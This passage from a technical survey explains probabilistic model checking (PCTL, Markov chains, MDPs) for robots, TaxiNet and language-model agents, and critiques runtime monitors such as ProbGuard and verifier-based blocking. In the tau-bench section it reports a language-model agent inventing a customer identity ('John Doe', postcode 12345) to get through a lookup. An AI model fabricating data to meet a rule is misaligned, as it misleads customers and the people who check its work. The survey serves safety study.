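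A yes-or-no question can need fewer runs. A sequential test can decide whether the mission risk is at most 0.002 or at least 0.004, with a 5% chance of error either way, and it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For a robot with a risk of 0.002, the test takes about 4,300 missions on average. If the true risk lies between the two values, the test may give either answer.

Sampling requires a fixed policy. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that statistical model checking does not suit models with nondeterminism (choices left open). A simulator that settles these choices by tossing a coin tests only one policy. If the driver in the crossing robot example is attentive half the time and distracted otherwise, the simulated mission risk would be about 0.026, but a driver who is always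 distracted raises it to 0.051.

Formulas without a deadline are also difficult to check by sampling, because every sampled run has to stop somewhere. The patrol robot ends up unsafe with probability 0.5, but its patrol lasts 10,000 steps on average. If the program cuts runs off after 1,000 steps and counts the unfinished ones as safe, it will report about 0.048 instead.

No fixed number of observations is enough for every chain, because a step with a tiny probability can go unseen for arbitrarily long. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier methods that avoid this problem by relying on prior knowledge. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the combination of ε and δ used above.) One method needs to know which transitions are possible, and another needs to know the smallest nonzero transition probability. If that minimum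 is 0.001, an observer who has seen the robot leave a state 3,000 times without taking a particular step can be 95% sure that the step is impossible.

### Learning a chain that is accurate for many formulas

Engineers will want to use a chain learned from data to check properties that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. Whether one learned chain can be accurate for all such properties depends on the logic used to express them. CTL path formulas apply one temporal operator to CTL state formulas, as in F collision or G EF stopped. If the modeller knows which steps are possible, enough data can bring the error in the probabilities of all these formulas below any chosen ε at once, with any chosen confidence below 100%. No amount of data can give the same guarantee for all LTL formulas.

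The difference arises because these CTL path formulas can express only finitely many conditions on a finite chain, whereas LTL formulas can describe ever longer stretches of a run. Each of the CTL formulas amounts to moving through one set of states until the chain reaches another, and there are only finitely many sets of states. Suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.5 at each step, and the learned chain has 0.501. An LTL formula built from nested Xs can be true exactly when more than 5,005,000 of the first 10 million turns go left. This formula is enormous but valid, and its probability is about 0.001 for the real robot and 0.999 for the learned chain. If the learned probability were closer to 0.5, a longer formula would produce the same gap.

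PCTL has a different problem, because a tiny error in a probability can change whether a threshold inside a formula is met. The crossing robot sets out from the kerb with probability 0.5, so P=?[F P≥0.5[X crossing]] returns 1. If the learned value is 0.4999, no state satisfies the inner formula, and the query returns 0. A simple bound such as P≥0.99[G ¬collision] is safe to check on a learned chain if the result clears the threshold by more than ε. For a nested formula, the inner probabilities need such a margin too.

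How much data the CTL guarantee takes depends on the conditioning of the chain. For F collision, take all the states from which a collision is still possible but has not yet happened. Find the smallest number of steps, ℓ, within which the chain has some chance of leaving this group from every state in it. The conditioning is the lowest of those chances. Let η be the largest total difference between the real and learned probabilities out of any one state. If both chains have the same possible steps, the error in the probability of F collision is less than

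ℓ × η / conditioning.

For the crossing robot, the group consists of the states waiting and crossing. From the kerb, the robot needs two steps to leave the group and does so with probability 0.5 × 0.982 = 0.491, so the error is below about 4η. The patrol robot has only a 0.0001 chance of ending its patrol at each step, so the formula only bounds its error by 10,000η, and the actual error can reach half of that. For example, suppose the learned chain gives the unsafe ending a probability of 0.000075 and the safe one 0.000025, instead of 0.00005 each. Then η is only 0.00005, but the probability of F unsafe rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

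By Hoeffding's inequality, halving η takes four times as much data. This guarantee would therefore require about six million times as many observations of the patrolling state as of the crossing state for the same accuracy in the result. It also requires many visits to every state with an uncertain next step, including states the agent rarely reaches.

Estimating a single mission risk, such as the probability of collision, takes much less data. If the engineer builds the chain by counting steps in complete missions, the chain's probability of collision equals the fraction of those missions that ended in a collision, because each intermediate state is entered as often as it is left. Learning the chain then takes no more data than estimating that one probability by sampling.

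### TaxiNet

Boeing's experimental taxiing system keeps a plane on the centre line with a camera and a neural network called TaxiNet, which estimates how far the plane is from the line and which way it is heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong. They grouped its outputs into five positions and three headings and tested it on 11,108 images. These are the results for heading:

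| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages become transition probabilities. At each step the model draws a random estimate of the plane's state, with probabilities that depend on the true state. The controller picks an action from the estimate, and the action moves the plane. For example, when the plane is heading right, there is a 10.7% chance that the network reads its heading as left. If the network also places the plane on the centre line, the controller turns it further right, and it exceeds the allowed angle of 35 degrees. Two PCTL queries give the probability of exceeding that angle and the probability of straying more than 8 metres from the line. The size of the network makes no difference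 because the model represents the network only by its error rates.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches patterns previously associated with errors. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those rose from 70% to 76%. The model with the guard had lower error probabilities. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. They report that aborting is very unlikely. Their model gives ten rejections in a row a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, because it treats each rejection as independent of the last. But if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too.

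Since the error rates are estimates, the researchers used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals for the results. FACT could handle only four steps of taxiing within two hours, whereas PRISM took under 0.1 seconds for 30 steps without intervals. FACT first derives one algebraic expression for the result in terms of all the unknown probabilities, and this expression grows quickly. The researchers also left out every misreading that never occurred in the data. This hardly changed the interval on a three-step model, where they could compare the two, but a count of zero is weak evidence that a misreading cannot happen. No image of a plane heading left was read as heading right, but with 2,101 images the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

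*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an interval MDP from recorded trajectories. It uses confidence intervals instead of single transition probabilities so that its safety estimates err on the side of caution.

The 2023 analysis assumed that the mix of images stays the same over time. Watson and colleagues tested how much this matters by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps, for a plane that starts on the line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9:

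| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for the dark. A confidence interval would not have helped, because more images of the same mixture would only have narrowed the interval around 0.307.

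Nobody knows the order of light and shade in advance, so Watson and colleagues also proved a rule that covers every order. The user looks for a condition on the plane's starting position that guarantees two things. Each stretch causes an error with probability at most ε, and the planes that avoid an error still meet the condition when the stretch ends. The probability of an error over k stretches, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is 26% for ε = 0.03 and ten stretches. The bound is not tight, and if no useful condition exists, ε has to cover the worst possible starting position.

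### When the past matters

A Markov chain assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the next step. The pooled TaxiNet model breaks this assumption because it draws the lighting independently for each picture, while a real plane that is in the dark now will probably still be in the dark a moment later. Most agents and their surroundings break it in some way. Drivers get tired, brakes wear out, and a language model's next action can depend on its whole conversation.

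The usual reply is to put the relevant history into the state, as Watson and colleagues did by modelling each kind of lighting separately. Suppose the crossing robot is far more likely to be hit when it retries a broken-off crossing, with a collision probability of 0.1. A chain built by counting steps in complete missions would still give the right overall risk, about 0.004, because the counts balance whether or not the Markov assumption holds. But the chain would wrongly satisfy P≥1[G(waiting → P≥0.99[¬collision U arrived])]. With a separate state for a robot that has just turned back, the formula fails, because the probability of arriving safely from that state is only about 0.9.

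Adding history to the state makes transition probabilities harder to estimate. Recording the last ten readings of a signal that is either red or green can multiply the number of states by 1,024, so the same data is spread across many more states. The modeller also has to guess which parts of the past matter.

If the environment changes in a way the state does not record, engineers can re-estimate the probabilities while the agent runs and repeat the check. An average over the agent's whole life reacts too slowly. Suppose a robot has had 20 collisions in 10,000 crossings, then its collision rate jumps to 0.02 and it has ten more in the next 500. Its lifetime average is only 0.0029 per crossing, so P≥0.997[G ¬collision] still passes. Using only recent crossings reacts faster but leaves less data and wider intervals. Engineers can also detect when the rate changed and discard earlier data; *Conservative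 Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) cites work by Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues on change-point detection for model checking at run time. For collisions, any of these methods may react too late, since even at a rate of 0.02 the first collision comes after 50 crossings on average. Tracking a more frequent event, such as hard braking, is probably better.

A third reply is to compute a bound that holds however the events depend on each other. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents. Its policies are in Datalog, a language of logical rules, rather than PCTL, but the problem is the same. In one example, an agent runs a redaction tool on one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability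 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1.

If these events are independent, the first file leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. Without independence, the tool may fail only on sensitive files, which raises 0.09 to 0.1, and the two leaks may never occur together, so the risk can reach 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions at a risk of 30% would block this one only if it used the second calculation. Repetition widens the gap. If the tool runs twice on the same file, its failure rate stays at p, because a tool that misses a name once will miss it again, whereas assuming independence gives p².

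Computing the exact worst case requires a linear program that grows exponentially with the number of facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute a slightly looser upper bound that tracks only pairs of events. They tested it on shell commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark. At a risk limit of 50%, their method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. Sampling that assumed independence blocked 83% of those actions, even when it used the upper limit of every input probability. When they instead declared all the input files positively correlated, the sampling method blocked actions that were within the limit. At a limit of 20%, only 61% of the actions it blocked were over the limit. The input probabilities were random numbers, so the test measures how close each method comes to the exact bound, not how many real leaks it prevents.

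For real tools, Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest bounding the failure rate from test data, using the same kind of calculation as for the 1,500 clean crossings. They assume an attacker cannot make the tool fail more often, a strong assumption if the attacker writes the text the tool has to redact.

Over long runs, a bound that allows for any dependence can become useless. If an agent merges ten files, each with a 10% chance of being sensitive, the result has a 65% chance of being sensitive if the files are independent, but 100% in the worst case. For the crossing robot, the risk over 1,000 missions is 87% under independence, and the bound is 100%. To get a lower figure than the bound, the engineer needs evidence about how the failures are related.

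## PCTL checks of learned policies and language-model agents

A trained neural network can act as a policy that takes a state and returns an action. An engineer who has an MDP of the environment can therefore check the network without analysing its weights. The network's actions fix every choice in the MDP, leaving a Markov chain that a PCTL checker can analyse.

### From a trained network to a Markov chain

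A program builds the chain from the initial state. It gives each state to the network, receives an action, and adds the states this action can lead to, with their probabilities from the MDP. It stops when no new states remain. For the crossing robot, a network that always holds at the kerb produces a chain with one state, and a network that always goes produces a chain with all four.

The time a check takes depends on the number of reachable states and how long the network takes to compute each output. The network's architecture doesn't otherwise matter. The result covers only the states in the chain, so if a sensor error puts the real robot in some other state, the network's behavior there is unchecked.

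One of the first large cases was ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system intended to replace TCAS. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as an MDP, solved it by dynamic programming and stored the resulting policy in a table, which the software uses to advise pilots. In 2014 Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic verification to ACAS X, writing their own tool, VeriCA, because existing tools were inadequate. The policy is already optimal for the designers' model and cost function, so a check on that same model mainly tests whether the cost function reflects what the designers wanted. A check on a different model, such as one with slower pilots, also tests how much the policy depends on the designers' assumptions.

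*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) applied PCTL to policies learned from an expert's demonstrations. In one example, the agent's probability of reaching an unsafe area within 10 steps must be below 5%, written P<0.05[F≤10 unsafe]. In 2022, Dennis Gross and others published COOL-MC, which automates the whole procedure for deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error. COOL-MC builds the Markov chain and passes it to the model checker Storm.

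### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to language models. For each state, the tool prompts the model with a description of the task and that state, and a parser turns the reply into an action. If the reply is invalid, the tool can use a default action.

They tried five small open models on three tasks: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a frozen lake without falling into the water, and trading shares without going bankrupt. Each query is for the probability of the bad outcome. The number of reachable states is in brackets, and the last row shows policies trained by reinforcement learning (RL).

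| Policy | Taxi: P=?[F empty] | Lake: P=?[F water] | Shares: P=?[F bankruptcy] |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n e4b | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| RL | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral never gets across the lake, although it seems to do best there. The start and the goal are in opposite corners of a 4 × 4 grid, six moves apart, so Mistral's four-state chain cannot contain the goal. The only policy that reaches just four states and no water is to go up every time, which keeps the agent in the top row forever, slipping from side to side. This is the same problem as the crossing robot that always holds, and the query P=?[¬water U goal] would have shown it by returning 0.

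The RL policy's 0.18 risk of ending in the water is close to the minimum for an agent that keeps trying to reach the goal. The ice sends the agent sideways two times out of three, and solving the equations for the grid shows that any policy certain to end in the water or at the goal has a risk of at least 3/17, or about 0.176.

The taxi results for the language models are less informative than they seem, because one simulated drive would have given the same answer. Each of these chains has as many transitions as states, so every state has a single successor, the whole chain is one run, and the probability can only be 0 or 1. The comparison with RL is also uneven, because the prompt mentions only the taxi's position and fuel, while the RL policy had learned to carry passengers.

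Waiting for the language model takes up most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake, while the other four models took under 15 seconds.

Gross and colleagues fix the random seed so that a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. With another seed, the model might choose differently in some states, and the PCTL verdict would then not apply. A deployed model that samples its replies is a randomised policy. Building its Markov chain requires the probability of each reply, which the software they used to run the models does not provide. The verdict also depends on the wording of the prompt and on the parser.

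Memory is a bigger obstacle, because most agents receive their whole conversation as input. If the prompt for the lake included the last five positions, the chain could have thousands of states instead of 17. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PCTL to the text itself, describing the language model as a Markov chain in PRISM's input language. The number of possible texts grows very quickly with length. Ten candidates for each of 20 words already give 10²⁰ texts.

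### Learning the chain from recorded runs

For most language-model agents, nobody has an MDP of the environment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of the agent, then uses it to predict problems during later runs.

One ProbGuard example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for longer than a time T while the stove is on. An expert first chooses yes-or-no predicates, in this case "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least T". Each combination of answers is one state, so there are at most eight. The expert also rules out impossible combinations and steps. ProbGuard then counts the steps in the recordings and applies Laplace smoothing.

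The requirement is AG ¬unsafe in CTL, and the corresponding PCTL query is P=?[G ¬unsafe]. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and compares it with a threshold θ. It intervenes if the probability is below θ, for example 0.86 when θ is 0.9. It can stop the agent, or it can add a warning to the prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the risky step, though the agent can ignore the warning.

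Computing the probability takes 430 milliseconds on average. But PRISM can compute it for every state in advance, so the monitor only has to look it up. This takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

The choice of predicates matters more than the speed. Wang and colleagues motivate ProbGuard by observing that an unattended stove gets more dangerous by the minute. If T is ten minutes, however, the three predicates above put an agent that left one minute ago in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so the monitor gives both the same probability. The state would have to include the elapsed time for the probability to reflect the growing danger.

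### An automaton for deadlines

ProbGuard does keep track of time for driving rules. Many of these rules have the form "whenever s happens, t must follow within K steps", such as "a car must stop within ten seconds of a yellow light". As with the task of patrolling two zones, PCTL does not allow a P in front of G(s → F≤K t).

Wang and colleagues solve this with a small automaton that runs alongside the chain. It starts in "idle". When s occurs without t, it goes to "wait(K)" and counts down by one at each step. If t occurs, it returns to "idle". If the count has reached zero and t hasn't occurred, it goes to "violation" and stays there. One counter is enough even if s occurs several times, because the oldest deadline expires first and a single t satisfies all of them.

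The checker then works on pairs of a chain state and an automaton state, and the rule becomes G ¬violation. The automaton has K + 3 states, so a limit of K = 100 steps can make the chain 103 times as large.

As printed, the automaton allows one step too many. Suppose K = 2 and s occurs at step 0. The automaton enters wait(2), then moves to wait(1) after step 1 and wait(0) after step 2. If t occurs at step 3, the automaton returns to idle, although the deadline has passed. Starting the count at K − 1 would fix this. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the error hardly matters for a ten-second limit, but a rule that requires a car to stop within 0.2 seconds would allow it 0.3.

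### Results in the household

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent driven by GPT-4o mini. The last column of the table adds a comparison they do not make, showing how many tasks the agent would complete if someone cancelled runs at random before they began, until the unsafe share was as low as with ProbGuard.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed with random cancelling |
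|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% | 59.38% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 20.6% |

The monitor beats random cancelling at every threshold, so its probabilities contain information about which runs will be unsafe. The strictest setting lowers the share of unsafe runs by 38 percentage points, but it also lowers the share of completed tasks by 49 points. At that setting, about 87% of runs end with neither an accident nor a finished task.

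Warnings work much better than stops for anyone who needs the tasks done. They remove about two thirds of the unsafe runs and keep 80.4% of the completions. (Dantas and colleagues, in their survey, give 80.4% as the completion rate itself, which is actually 47.74%.)

Stopping the agent is not always safe either. If the monitor halts it outside the kitchen with the stove on, the run ends without a violation, but the stove stays on. A real household would need a rule for what happens next, such as switching the stove off remotely.

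### Results on the road

The driving tests show how the monitor works on an agent without a language model. They used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules. The table gives the warning time in seconds before each violation in seven scenarios.

| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop for yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| stop for red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
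| stop for red light, second | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| stop for red light, third | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| no collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| no collision, second | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| stop in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| false alarms in safe driving | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The long warnings at θ = 0.7 have little value because the monitor also raises the alarm during safe driving. Only θ = 0.3 avoids false alarms, but at that setting three of the seven warnings come less than a second before the violation. Wang and colleagues count all seven as detected, but one check takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning time of 0.01 seconds leaves no time to react.

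A threshold of 0.3 is also strange for a safety monitor, because the monitor raises no alarm when the predicted risk of a violation is 69%. In one scenario, the chain gives a slow car a 47% risk of collision with nothing in its way and a 57% risk with another vehicle ahead. Wang and colleagues call these figures well calibrated, but they do not report how often cars in each of these states actually crash, which is needed to show calibration.

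The ProbGuard paper compares its monitor with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. At its most sensitive setting, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in two. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the table is not enough to determine which monitor is better at that setting.

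### Useful warnings and certified probabilities

ProbGuard has a PAC guarantee for the learned probability of staying safe. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for an error of at most ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household agent needs between 530 and about 100,000 recordings, depending on the task, and the driving system needs between 185 and 1,016. They used 30 for each task or scenario, which they acknowledge is too few for the guarantee.

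The smallest of these figures, 185, is the number Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate a single probability. With 30 recordings, the same inequality gives an error of up to 0.25. A state with an estimate of 0.86 could have a true probability anywhere from 0.61 to 1, so it could be above or below a threshold of 0.9.

Even with the full number of recordings, the estimate can be off by up to ε = 0.1, so an estimate of 0.99 is compatible with a true probability of 0.89, which is below the threshold of 0.9. A reliable check against that threshold would need a much smaller ε, perhaps 0.01, which takes about a hundred times as many recordings.

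The driving figures also depend on a weaker guarantee. The car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, the same difficulty as with the patrol robot, so the stronger guarantee would need an impractical amount of data. Wang and colleagues therefore omit smoothing for driving and settle for a bound on one property. Without smoothing, a dangerous step that never occurred in the recordings has probability 0 in these chains.

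The ProbGuard monitor can still be useful. The evidence for it is the drop in unsafe runs, and that evidence would be just as good if ProbGuard's probabilities were arbitrary scores. But an engineer cannot put the 0.9 into a safety case as the probability that the agent stays safe.

The experiments have a narrower scope than a product would need. Each chain comes from recordings of the same task or scenario in which the monitor later runs, so the results do not show how well the monitor would work in a new kitchen. The recordings also show the agent without a monitor, so once a warning changes the agent's behaviour, the chain no longer describes what the agent will do next.

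### Learning while the agent runs

Roham Koohestani's AgentGuard (2025) addresses part of this problem. According to Dantas and colleagues, it learns an MDP of the agent's behaviour while the agent runs and repeatedly checks the MDP's quantitative properties with probabilistic model checking. Its model can follow changes in the agent's behaviour, unlike ProbGuard's chain, which stays fixed after the recordings.

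Such a model is least reliable at the beginning, when it is based on only a few steps. An MDP also needs more data than a Markov chain, because it has separate probabilities for each action in each state. If an agent has used a tool twice without trouble, that is almost no evidence about the risk of a third use. A monitor of this kind therefore needs a cautious rule for actions the agent has rarely taken.

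Work of this sort is still rare. Among the 38 studies they surveyed, Dantas and colleagues found probabilistic model checking of agents' plans only in ProbGuard, and outside those studies they name only AgentGuard. Their count leaves out the language-model policies that Gross and colleagues checked. None of these systems checks a written plan against PCTL properties before the plan runs, as CaMeLoT does for CTL. That check would require a probability for every uncertain step, such as the chance that a tool fails or that a search returns the wrong file. An engineer could leave the other branches as choices and compute the worst case over them.

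### The cost of blocking actions

A monitor that blocks unsafe actions must still leave the agent a way to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish their tasks under such monitoring. It is the source of the survey's figures that monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents safely completed under 5% of tasks in most settings.

They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. Their main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule. In PCTL terms, this share is a sampling estimate of P=?[¬violation U done], which has the same form as the crossing robot's requirement to arrive without a collision.

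The verifier in this study is the agent's own language model with a different prompt that includes the rules, not a model checker. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal goes through anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

| Model and domain | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, verifier | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier |
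|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Without the verifier, the agents completed at most 2.6% of their tasks safely. With it, the rate was the same or slightly higher, so blocking cannot be the reason the rate is low. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, but these agents took unsafe routes even when nothing blocked them.

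The 94% comes only from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop domain, where nearly all its violations involved invented data. In one run without a verifier, a customer did not want to give personal details, so the agent tried the name John Doe with the postcode 12345. The lookup tool accepted this, and the task counted as a success. Sah and colleagues note that a text-only verifier has trouble telling whether an identifier is genuine. Unsafe successes in the shop barely fell, from 21.2% to 20.9%, so the 94% probably leaves out most of these inventions.

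They propose a simple program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. This requirement concerns the order of events, so CTL or LTL can state it without probabilities. The program would also have to accept identifiers supplied by the user, or the agent could never look up a customer by name.

In the study, runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as runs without one. The agents also seldom recovered well after the verifier rejected an action. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the airline tasks in which this happened, but its overall success rate was only slightly higher, at 23%, so the rejections probably did not cause most of the failures. Both models are small, and Sah and colleagues say that larger ones may recover differently.

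ProbGuard's household results are better evidence that blocking reduces task completion, because the agent completed 59% of its tasks without a monitor and 10% with the strictest one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which checks an agent's actions before they run, observes that a verifier can be perfectly safe by refusing everything. It therefore sets a minimum level of safety, then chooses the threshold that allows the most correct actions. Applied to the household table with a limit of 15% unsafe runs, this rule selects warnings at θ = 0.9. With a limit of 10%, it selects stopping at θ = 0.7, where the agent completes one task in five.

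## Requirements and questions outside the two logics

CTL and PCTL cannot express some common requirements on agents, such as low average energy use or a stop button that works whatever the robot does. Other formalisms can, but most require more computation, more information in the model, or tools that are still prototypes.

### Conditions on the whole path

Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to its charger forever, with probability at least 0.99. The natural formula is P≥0.99[GF at_charger], which is not legal PCTL because F has no P of its own. On a finite Markov chain, an equivalent PCTL formula exists:

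P≥0.99[F P≥1[G P≥1[F at_charger]]]

The inner part is true in the states from which the robot is certain to keep returning to the charger. On a finite chain, a run that keeps returning forever reaches such a state with probability 1.

The engineer needs the richer logic PCTL* for tasks with several stages, such as the zone patrol. *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that PRISM accepts PCTL*. The checker translates the LTL formula into an automaton that runs alongside the model, as ProbGuard does for deadlines. Long formulas can make this very slow, as in policy synthesis for LTL requirements.

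Checking that something happens infinitely often can reveal faults that checking that it eventually happens would miss. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which processes in a ring pass tokens to a random neighbour, and tokens that meet merge into one. With probability 1, a single token eventually remains. This is still true if one process is broken and never passes its token on, but that process then keeps the last token forever. If the processes were robots and the token were the right to use a shared charger, the other robots would run out of power. Requiring every process to have the token infinitely often exposes the fault.

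### Average cost and tail risk

PCTL cannot express a limit on the average energy or time a mission takes, so tools such as PRISM add a reward operator, R. For example, R≤5[F done] requires the expected total reward until "done" to be at most 5. If every step counts as 1, the crossing robot takes 3.05 steps on average to arrive or collide. Computing this takes little extra work because the checker solves linear equations much like those for probabilities. The expected number of steps to arrive, R=?[F arrived], is infinite because the robot has a 0.2% chance of colliding instead, and PRISM assigns an infinite reward to runs that never reach the target.

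An average can hide rare but very bad outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The road takes 8 or 12 minutes, with equal probability. The courtyard usually takes 5 minutes, but with probability 0.05 the gate is locked and the robot needs 105 minutes.

| Route | Average | Value-at-risk at 10% | Conditional value-at-risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| courtyard | 10 | 5 | 55 |

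Value-at-risk (VaR) at 10% is the smallest number of minutes that the robot exceeds with probability at most 10%. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. For the courtyard, half of the worst 10% take 105 minutes and half take 5, so the CVaR is 55 minutes.

The courtyard is the better route by VaR, and would still be if a locked gate delayed the robot by 1,000 minutes. A PCTL bound has the same weakness. With a clock in the model, the courtyard satisfies P≤0.1[F over_5_minutes] however long the delay is. Adding P≤0.01[F over_60_minutes] would rule out the courtyard, but each bound limits only how often the robot exceeds one value, not by how much.

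Minimising CVaR is harder than minimising an average. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, proves that the best policy may need exponential memory, because the best action can depend on how much time has passed. Once a run is certain to be among the worst 10%, only its expected remaining time matters. Before that, it may be worth accepting a longer expected time to improve the chance of finishing soon.

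Meggendorfer gives two exact algorithms that both take exponential time in the worst case. He tested them on a robot that must reach its charging station through an area where a janitor wanders. On the largest grid, with 12,796 states, the faster algorithm took 221 seconds and the slower one did not finish within an hour. Minimising the average took 15 seconds. An engineer can also require a policy to satisfy limits on CVaR, VaR and the average together, a problem studied in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018).

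### Conditional probability

The requirement "given a sensor fault, the robot stops with probability at least 0.9" concerns a conditional probability, which is the probability of a fault followed by a stop divided by the probability of a fault. PCTL has no division, and the nearest PCTL formula, P≥1[G(fault → P≥0.9[F stop])], is stricter because it applies to every kind of fault separately. Suppose 90% of faults affect the camera and 10% affect the wheels, and the robot stops after 99% of camera faults but only 50% of wheel faults. The conditional probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941, so the original requirement holds, but the PCTL formula fails because of the wheel faults.

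On a Markov chain, a tool can compute a conditional probability by dividing one probability by another. On an MDP, dividing the two maximum probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose a fast policy causes a fault with probability 0.1 and then stops half the time, while a slow policy causes a fault with probability 0.001 and then stops 99% of the time. Both maxima come from the fast policy, and their ratio is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, but the highest conditional probability is 0.99, from the slow policy. The checker therefore needs a method that optimises the ratio directly.

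### Comparing runs and policies

PCTL compares a probability with a fixed number, never with another probability. It is still enough to check that a robot is no riskier than a human driver if both policies are fixed, because the engineer can compute the two collision probabilities and compare them. A richer logic is necessary when the requirement covers many policies or pairs of states at once.

Suppose a software agent must not reveal through its behaviour whether a customer is ill. Whatever policy it follows, it must refuse a request with the same probability for ill and healthy customers. HyperPCTL can state this:

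∀σ ∀s(σ) ∀s′(σ): (ill in s ∧ healthy in s′) → P(F refuse from s) = P(F refuse from s′)

Here σ is a policy, and s and s′ are starting states under that policy. If a model contains both the robot and the human driver, with separate starting states, a formula of the same form with ≤ compares their collision risks.

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extended HyperPCTL from Markov chains to MDPs and proved that checking it on MDPs is undecidable in general. Checking becomes decidable if policies may use neither memory nor randomness, and is then NP-complete for formulas with a single "there is a policy" quantifier. This restriction can change the answer. For example, the crossing robot can arrive with probability exactly 0.49 only under a policy with both memory and randomness, so the restricted check would find no policy that achieves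 this. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduced an alternative logic, PHL, for which checking is also undecidable on MDPs.

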